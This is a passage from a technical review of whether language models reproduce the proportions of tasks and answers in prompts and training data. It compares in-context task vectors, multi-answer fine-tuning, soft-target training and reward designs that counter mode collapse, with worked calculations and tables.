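The experiment matches the tasks on both frequency and difficulty. Llama-3's pretraining text surely contains far more sums in digits than in French, so its skew could come from task frequency as well as difficulty. To separate the two, one could train the small model on prompts in which one position comes up ten times as often as another, or on one easy task and one hard task that come up equally often. If only the first change produced an uneven split on balanced prompts, frequency would be the better explanation.

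### Matching the proportions or settling on one task

It is a little surprising that the small model followed the proportions at all. If every prompt in training contains one task, an ideal learner should use the examples to work out which task it is. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) describes such a learner. As the examples accumulate, it puts all of its probability on the one task that explains them best. The theory in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also assumes one task per prompt.

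Suppose each example is nine times as probable under its own task as under the other one. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ examples, a learner that starts without a preference and believes in a single task has odds of

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(B \mid \text{examples})} = 9^{\,n_A - n_B}$$

| Examples of A / B | Task share of A if the model matches proportions | Task share of A if it believes in one task |
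|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 / 19 | 52.5% | 98.8% |
| 24 / 16 | 60% | over 99.99% |

An even split on a balanced prompt is therefore weak evidence of which kind of learner a model is, because both kinds produce it. The uneven prompts distinguish them, and on those the small model's results were much closer to the middle column.

The single-task learner's tie is also fragile. If examples of B were only six times as probable under their own task, the odds after 20 examples of each would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of A. Llama-3's split of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22% is uneven, but far less so.

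Research on models' internal activity suggests how they could match the proportions of tasks in a prompt. Xiong and colleagues extracted *task vectors*, patterns of internal activity that represent the task a prompt demonstrates, from Llama-3 8B. The vector for a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for its component tasks, and its position depended on their proportions. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the model, without any examples in the prompt, the model assigned probability to both tasks' answers. But it assigned more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, and its probabilities followed the weights less closely, so averaging is only part of the mechanism. They also proved that a seven-layer transformer can weight tasks by their share of the examples, but training may not find this solution.

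In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured each example's separate contribution to the prompt's task representation, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A weighted sum of these contributions closely reproduced the full representation, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). If the same holds for mixed prompts, twenty examples of one task and twenty of another would produce a representation about midway between those of the two tasks.

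However, later examples tended to count for more, although this effect weakened in prompts with ten examples. Clear examples also counted for more than ambiguous ones, so a prompt with equal numbers of examples may not support its tasks equally. For instance, "Noon → n" fits both the first-letter and the last-letter task, even if the evaluator meant it to illustrate only one. Random ordering should cancel out the effect of position over 100 prompts, but not the effect of one task having clearer examples than another. Wang and colleagues' prompts each demonstrated a single task, so nobody knows yet how large this effect is in mixtures.

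A second follow-up seems at first to support the single-task learner. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences of dice rolls, each from one biased die out of a fixed set. On new sequences from the same dice, the models' internal state was close to a weighted average of the dice's task vectors, where each die's weight approximated the probability that it was in use. As a sequence got longer, the weights converged on the true die.

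But Yan and colleagues found a second mode for dice that were not in the training set. A model trained on enough different dice could predict rolls of an unfamiliar one by counting how often each face had come up, and it did this in a nearly separate part of its internal state. Counting would automatically match the proportions of a mixture, because a sequence that draws equally on two dice has face frequencies halfway between theirs. Mixed prompts were likewise not in the training data of Xiong and colleagues' small model, so its behaviour doesn't contradict the first mode, but whether it used anything like the second is an open question.

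### Would more examples remove the preference?

A model might also estimate the proportions from the prompt, as one estimates a coin's bias from its flips. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested this with coin flips. The models had biased priors and were mostly unaffected by explicit statements of the coin's bias, but they updated on the flips in the prompt roughly according to Bayes' rule. Most of the remaining error came from the priors.

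If task mixtures work the same way, a preference is like a number of imaginary examples that the model adds to the real ones. For Llama-3 to give digits 53% of the probability on the four answers after 20 examples of each task, it would have to start with about 48 imaginary examples in digits:

$$\frac{20 + 48}{80 + 48} \approx 0.53$$

With 40 real examples per task, the figure should then fall to about 42%, and with 200 to about 29%. If the cause were a lack of competence, the figure wouldn't fall this way unless the extra examples also taught the model to do the task. Varying the number of examples at a fixed 50/50 ratio would therefore be an easy way to learn more about the cause.

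Another test that takes little compute would be to sample several answers, adding each one to the prompt as a new example. If a model matches proportions and starts with 20 examples of each of two tasks, its long-run split will stay around 50/50, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The single-task learner from the table would assign 90% probability to one task after one answer, and nearly 99% after two in a row from the same task.

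Xiong and colleagues describe a similar-sounding effect, "generation collapse", in which a model tends to continue with a single task after the first token. They present it as a limitation because it prevents the model from writing out several answers at once. But a model that matches its examples should keep to one task within each answer. After writing "ciento", for example, it has to finish the number in Spanish, and repeated samples will still show the split between tasks.

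### Do larger models follow the proportions more closely?

Xiong and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the answer distribution. They tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six tasks that take a two-digit number: repeat it, negate it, add 1, subtract 1, double it or square it. Each prompt had 60 examples. In one condition the tasks were equally common, in another a single task supplied half of the examples, and in a third three tasks supplied 25% each and the other three 8.3% each.

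The first measure, $r$, counts the tasks whose correct answers are among the model's six most probable outputs. It rose with model size in nearly every comparison. This shows that larger models can do more of the tasks, but a model could score a perfect 6 while putting 95% of its probability on one answer and 1% on each of the other five.

The second measure is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities on the six answers and the proportions in the prompt, which is zero for a perfect match. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had the lowest values, which differed little between the three conditions. Even these values were not low, as the best result for the equal mixture is around 1.5 in the published chart.

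A value of 1.5 nats means different things depending on the order of the two distributions. The printed formula puts the model's distribution first, so the result would be infinite if the sum included any probability the model gives to strings other than the six answers. If the sum covers only the six answers and the model gives them all of its probability, 1.5 nats corresponds to the 95/1/1/1/1/1 split, an extreme preference for one answer. With the order reversed, a model could score 1.5 by giving 78% of its probability to other strings and splitting the rest evenly over the six answers. The chart therefore doesn't show whether larger models score lower because they have weaker preferences among the answers or because they give less probability to other strings.

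Much of the improvement may well be in competence, because squaring a two-digit number is much harder than repeating it. Suppose a small and a large model both attempt each task a sixth of the time, but the small one squares correctly in 30% of attempts and the large one in 90%. The probability of the correct square then rises from 5% to 15%, close to the target of 16.7%, with no change in task share. Repeating the comparison with the retrieval tasks, or reporting outside mass separately for each model size, would settle this.

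### What prompts can reveal about trained mixtures

Prompt experiments show that a pretrained model can strongly favour one of several equally common tasks even when it can do all of them. Li and colleagues' explanation depends on this, but their own data could not establish it. The preference may not survive fine-tuning, because each batch of cross-entropy training on a balanced dataset pushes the task share towards one half, and there is no such pressure when a model processes a prompt.

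The standard for success is also different, because a pretrained model's best response to a mixed prompt depends on how similar lists continue in ordinary text. There, a list with two kinds of answer may well contain a pattern or a mistake, so an even split isn't always the best response.

Prompted and fine-tuned models also differ in where their competence at each task comes from. In a prompt, it comes almost entirely from pretraining, while a fine-tuned model may learn one of the two tasks largely from the new data. A pair that looks balanced in a prompt could become unbalanced in training if the model learns one task faster, and the reverse could also happen.

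It would be most informative to study the two kinds of mixture together. A researcher could take one current open model and a few dozen task pairs, measure the task share for each pair in balanced prompts, then fine-tune the model on the same pairs and measure the shares again. If the pairs most skewed towards one task in the prompt were also the most skewed after fine-tuning, with competence held equal, that would be direct evidence of a preference left over from pretraining.

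## Training methods that bring the output distribution closer to the data

Ordinary fine-tuning often gives a model one answer per example, so the model has to learn the proportions from many inputs. Trainers can instead show it several answers to each prompt, train it on the target probabilities themselves, or reward it for sampling in the right proportions. All three methods reduce the measured mismatch between the model's output distribution and the target, but nobody appears to have tried them on task pairs like antonyms and entailments.

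### Several answers to each prompt

Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, study what happens when a dataset contains $K$ answers to each prompt instead of one. The "lottery" is the chance process that decides which acceptable answer a model is trained on.

Extra answers matter most for a model that memorises its data. If "large" appears with a single answer, the model memorises a 100/0 split, a distance of 0.5 from an even split. With four answers drawn at random from an even mixture, the average distance is 0.19, and with 16 it is 0.10.

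Extra answers also make the average training loss a more reliable estimate of the loss on all possible data. For a fixed model, $N$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt, the variance of this estimate is

$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y|x}}{NK}$$

Here $V_x$ measures how much the average loss differs between prompts, and $V_{y|x}$ how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. Adding answers per prompt shrinks only the $V_{y|x}$ term, while adding prompts shrinks both terms. If adding a new prompt took no more work than adding another answer to an existing one, it would be best to add new prompts. But people often have to write or check prompts, while generating another answer with a model takes little work.

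Suppose a prompt costs $C_p$ and each answer costs $C_r$. A budget $B$ then pays for $B/(C_p + KC_r)$ prompts, so the variance is proportional to

$$(C_p + KC_r)\left(V_x + \frac{V_{y|x}}{K}\right)$$

This is lowest at

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{y|x}}{V_x}\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

In one simulation by Amin and colleagues, a prompt cost 4, an answer cost 1 and the budget was 400. The variance within prompts was about seven times the variance between them, so $K^*$ was $\sqrt{7 \times 4}$, or about 5.3.

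| Answers per prompt | Prompts the budget buys | Variance, if $V_x = 1$ and $V_{y\mid x} = 7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 40 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 33 | 0.057 |
| 16 | 20 | 0.072 |

When Amin and colleagues trained small networks at these settings, the loss on new data was lowest at six to eight answers per prompt, close to the prediction.

The formula describes noise, though, and noise in a balanced dataset is as likely to favour entailments as antonyms. Reducing the noise makes the split for each word more accurate but doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one task.

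### Choosing answers at random or by reward

Developers often generate many candidate answers to a prompt and train on only some of them. If they choose uniformly at random, the training set has the same expected proportions of each answer as all the candidates together.

Selecting answers by reward changes their proportions. Suppose half of the candidates for "large" are "small" and half are "big", and the scoring model rates "small" slightly higher. If developers keep only the highest-scoring of four candidates, "big" is kept only when all four are "big", which happens 6% of the time. With eight candidates, this falls to 0.4%, so a larger pool makes the distortion worse. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the pool grows, the training signal approaches that of whichever kind of answer dominates the top scores.

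If a model that splits its acceptable answers 62/38 generates the candidates, choosing among them at random will give the new training set the same skew. With a task pair, trainers know the kinds of answer in advance, so they can do better than random choice by giving every word one antonym and one entailment, which removes the noise in the split.

For their main experiments, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters. They kept the number of training steps fixed and measured the loss on reference answers to new prompts.

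| Dataset | $V_{y\mid x}/V_x$ | Loss, one random answer | Loss, one best answer | Loss, two random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 0.792 | 0.809 | 0.712 |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 1.556 | 1.602 | 1.515 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.052 | 1.065 | 1.038 |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 0.909 | 0.951 | 0.893 |

Training on a second random answer reduced the loss on every dataset, by 10% on CodeContests and by 1% to 3% on the others. Training on the single best answer was always worse than training on a random one. On Gold, training on 16 random answers reduced the loss to 1.441, and the loss also fell for the six other models tested.

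Training on more answers lowered quality. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers from the trained model and recorded the highest reward-model score. The average of these scores was 10.6 after training on one random answer and 8.3 after training on 16. Much weaker models had written Gold's reference answers, so matching them more closely isn't necessarily an improvement.

The results also don't show how much of the gain came from better proportions among acceptable answers. As the T5-base figures illustrated, loss depends far more on the total probability of acceptable answers than on how evenly that probability is spread across them.

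Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit may come from having more varied data. Amin and colleagues built a dataset with four wordings of each request. Training on one wording with one answer gave a loss of 1.691, and adding three more answers lowered it to 1.622. Four wordings with a different answer each gave 1.616, so the model seems to pool what it learns from similar prompts. But four wordings with nearly identical answers still gave most of the improvement, with a loss of 1.630.

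### Learning from many people's answers

Surveys provide target distributions that nobody has to design. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, used 55 short passages in which about 40 people had guessed each next word. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to give each word a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on prompts repeated once per person, with that person's word as the answer.

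Groot and colleagues then sampled 40 words from the model at each point in new passages and computed the total variation distance from the human answers. The noise floor is high because people's guesses vary so much. They estimated it by splitting the people into two groups and comparing the groups' answers, which they call the oracle baseline.

| Training data | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
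| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The passage's actual next word | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| The most common human answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Oracle (people compared with people) | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the answers closed 85% of Mistral's gap to the oracle and 35% of GPT-2's, but training on only the most common answer achieved most of this improvement. Training on the full distribution lowered the distance by a further 0.064 for Mistral and only 0.006 for GPT-2. The models mainly learned which word people are most likely to say, rather than how often people say the alternatives.

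The oracle is also a little too lenient, because each half of the human sample has only about 20 answers, while the other comparisons use about 40 on each side. The smaller samples add sampling noise, so a perfect model would probably score below 0.443.

After this training, Mistral did worse on factual questions with a single correct answer, while GPT-2 improved slightly from a low starting point. Training a model to vary its answers may therefore also make it vary them on questions with only one correct answer.

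Jo trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on two kinds of survey. The first had 1,506 multiple-choice questions about political opinions. The loss weighted each option by the share of people who had chosen it, so the model saw the full distribution for every training question. On test questions, the mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and the survey's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, nearly as low as the 0.12 on training questions.

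Adjusting the temperature achieves some of this gain without training. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the survey result in advance. In a further experiment, training on one topic, such as religion or technology, also brought the model closer to public opinion on nearly every other topic.

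The second survey consisted of open-ended questions from *Family Feud*, and the model's answers stayed far from the human distribution. Jo trained on a tenth of the 8,714 questions and gave extra weight to the first token of each answer. The total variation distance on test questions fell from about 0.74 to 0.67. Even on training questions, the distance was 0.60.

Roughly half of the small improvement on test questions came from the model more often naming at least one answer that people had given. The share of questions on which it named none, and so scored the maximum distance of 1, fell from about 30% to 20%. Multiple-choice prompts avoid this problem because they list every answer, but the inputs in a task pair don't.

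The side effects were hard to predict. Training on opinion questions lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while training on *Family Feud* raised it. But the *Family Feud* model stopped about a third of its short stories too early and often wrote only the setup of a joke.

### Training on known distributions

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to generate random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. They compared two kinds of training data. *Soft targets* give the model the correct probability of every possible next token. *Hard targets* are ordinary examples, each with one number drawn from the distribution.

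Suppose the number should be 12 with a probability of 20%, 15 with 30% and 27 with 50%, and the model writes one digit at a time. The soft target for the first digit is then 50% for "1" and 50% for "2". After a "1", the target for the second digit is 40% for "2" and 60% for "5", because 12 and 15 occur in the ratio 2 to 3.

Hard targets lead to the same optimum but give a noisier signal. Baldelli and colleagues therefore drew 16 numbers per prompt in each pass through the data and trained for 1,988 steps instead of 189. Both methods reduced the Wasserstein error by a median factor of two to four, on new kinds of distribution as well as on familiar ones with new parameters. They found no significant difference between the methods when both were trained for the same number of steps.

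So a model can learn to match a distribution from ordinary sampled answers if it sees enough of them. This is evidence against the idea that matching fails because each fine-tuning example gives only one answer. But these prompts name the distribution, whereas a model trained on a task pair has to infer the proportions from its data.

The training carried over to some requests with no stated distribution. When asked repeatedly for things like a random city or animal, Qwen3-14B gave a different answer 49% of the time after training with soft targets, up from 11%. When asked for medical quiz questions with the correct option spread evenly over A, B, C and D, four models spread it significantly more evenly after training, but seven wrote fewer usable questions.

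The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell substantially. For eight of the 12 models, the average score on a set of general benchmarks was highest before the training. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on numbers without reasoning may have taught the models to answer too briefly. Ordinary language modelling declined much less. With soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted text from a range of domains at least as well as before.

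Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, a model generates a group of answers to one prompt, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable. This doesn't work if the reward measures how well the whole group matches the target distribution, because every answer then gets the same reward and none is above average.

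Their solution rewards each answer according to how rare it is among the others. If $q(x)$ is the target probability of answer $x$ and $\hat p(x)$ is its frequency in the rest of the group, the reward is

$$2\,\big(q(x) - \hat p(x)\big)$$

Suppose the target is an even split and a group of 64 answers contains "small" 40 times and "big" 24 times. For each "small", 39 of the other 63 answers are the same, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.619), or −0.24. Each "big" gets a reward of +0.27. Training then raises the probability of "big" until the two are about equally common.

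Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way and tested it on five kinds of distribution absent from its training data. The error is the median excess total variation.

| Method | Sampling error | MMLU (general knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Cross-entropy on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
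| Their reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy had a lower error than the reward (0.094 versus 0.161) when the targets were kinds of distribution seen in training but with new parameters. It severely damaged other abilities in this experiment, but that may not be inherent to cross-entropy. When Baldelli and colleagues used it with LoRA, their models' MMLU scores rose slightly on average.

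The reward also worked when the prompt didn't give the probabilities. After training on stated survey results and draws from an urn, the model had to infer the distribution from a description of the urn's contents or the respondent's country. Its excess error was 56% to 69% lower than before training, but its MMLU score fell by 2.1 points in this version of the experiment.

Sorensen and colleagues trained models on a broad collection of tasks with varied answers. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, their models had a lower loss than the original pretrained models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free-text tasks, gains were rare, and 28 of 33 comparisons were ties. The Gemma and Qwen models with instruction tuning, the usual training for chat, were less well calibrated than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons.

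### How rewarding correct answers concentrates probability

Much of today's reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that all models that are always right therefore get the same reward, however they divide their answers among the correct options.

The usual penalty for moving away from the original model is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new model and the original. For a model that can represent any distribution, a very small $\beta$ leads to what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1.

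Even this ideal outcome would remove T5-base's errors without changing its 62/38 lean towards antonyms.

Real models can't represent every distribution, so the outcome can be much worse. Dymetman gives an example with three correct answers, to which the filtered model assigns 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect model is right 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer, and its distance is 0.54. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the second model scores higher because the extra five points of accuracy outweigh the penalty for losing variety.

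The path of training adds to the problem. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that adjusts the probabilities of its answers directly. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two correct answers with the same reward have the same $a$, which is positive as long as the model still makes mistakes. The more probable answer's lead therefore grows, although neither answer is better. The table applies the equation to a model that starts with T5-base's probabilities. It assumes one acceptable antonym and one acceptable entailment, treats all wrong answers as a single outcome, and leaves out the penalty.

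| Share of all answers that are correct | Antonym's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 21% (start) | 62% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 91% |

By the time the model has almost stopped making mistakes, a modest lean has become a strong one.

To prevent this, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the answer's frequency in the group. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, so equally good answers become equally likely. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, standard GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered them all.

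However, giving each answer equal probability favours tasks with many answers, as TaskBench500's usual sampling does. To reproduce a balanced dataset, trainers would have to set the rewards to the target proportions, such as 0.5 for a word's only antonym and 0.1 for each of its five synonyms.

It might be simpler to avoid reinforcement learning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that minimising the KL divergence from the target to the model would make the model cover every kind of answer, but that this requires samples from the target distribution. Nobody has such samples for reasoning problems, but the balanced dataset for a task pair consists of them, so ordinary cross-entropy training already minimises this divergence.

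### Several answers in one response

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (published at ICML as *Escaping the Mode*), Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write several different answers in a single response and rewarded it for the number of correct ones. They compared Qwen3-8B trained to give three answers with the same model trained to give one answer and sampled three times.

| | Sampled three times | Three answers in one response |
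|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis: share of answers that are correct | 62% | 79% |
| Medical diagnosis: accuracy of a single answer | 50% | 42% |
| Medical diagnosis: tokens used | 1,191 | 677 |
| Programming: correct programs per three answers | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Programming: accuracy of a single answer | 29% | 49% |

The medical cases often have more than one plausible diagnosis. The multi-answer model's 30 answers per case included about eight different diagnoses, compared with about four for the single-answer model. The main drawback of multi-answer training was lower single-answer accuracy on the medical cases, though this accuracy did not fall in programming.

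This reward encourages variety but does not control the proportions of synonyms and antonyms. A model asked for two answers for "large" gets the same reward for "big" and "sizeable" as for "big" and "small", so it could still leave out antonyms completely.

In another version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the reward includes a proper scoring rule for these confidences. This lowered the calibration error for whole sets of diagnoses from 0.13 to 0.02. But well-calibrated confidences need not match the answer frequencies in the data. The right confidence is 100% for both "small" and "big", because both answers are correct, even if the data are split evenly between them.

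The model was also overconfident that one of its answers was right. Puri and colleagues tested it on trivia questions after removing some of the text needed to answer them. Its three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, but its confidences tended to add up to 100%.

### The lean towards easier tasks remains untested

Nobody knows whether these methods reduce a model's tendency to favour easier tasks. None of the studies measured how well a model could produce each kind of answer when trained on it alone, and then checked whether the harder kind appeared less often in the model's output than in the training data. Some of the answers were surely harder than others. Rare diagnoses are probably harder to name than common ones, and some of the words that people guessed were more obscure than others.

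The two hypothetical models that could each explain T5-base's 13% and 8% illustrate what such a test might find. The even-handed model attempts both tasks equally often but is better at antonyms, while the biased model is equally good at both but attempts antonyms more often. Reinforcement learning shifts a model's attempts towards whichever task has the higher average reward per attempt. The table shows this average under three schemes, for words with one acceptable answer per task, treating all wrong words as the same invalid answer.

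| Reward | Even-handed model, antonym / entailment | Biased model, antonym / entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any acceptable answer | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Arabi and colleagues' reward | −0.98 / −1.19 | −1.09 / −1.07 |
| Sinha and colleagues' reward | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 2.6 |

The ordinary reward pushes the even-handed model towards antonyms because the model succeeds at them more often. Arabi and colleagues' reward does the same, although it is meant to match the target. The model gives so many invalid answers that avoiding them raises this reward more than evening out the valid ones. If the model's competence were 95% at antonyms and 90% at entailments, invalid answers would be rare and the same reward would push it towards entailments. The reward is therefore likely to work as intended only once a model can do both tasks well.

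Sinha and colleagues' reward doesn't change how often the even-handed model attempts each task, but it moves the model that favours antonyms towards entailments. Cross-entropy has a similar effect, because it is lowest when the model attempts both tasks equally often, however good it is at each. Training on several answers per word or on full target probabilities keeps that minimum and makes it harder for the model to memorise a single answer. These methods could therefore correct a preference for antonyms, but a model that still knows fewer entailments would still give fewer correct ones.
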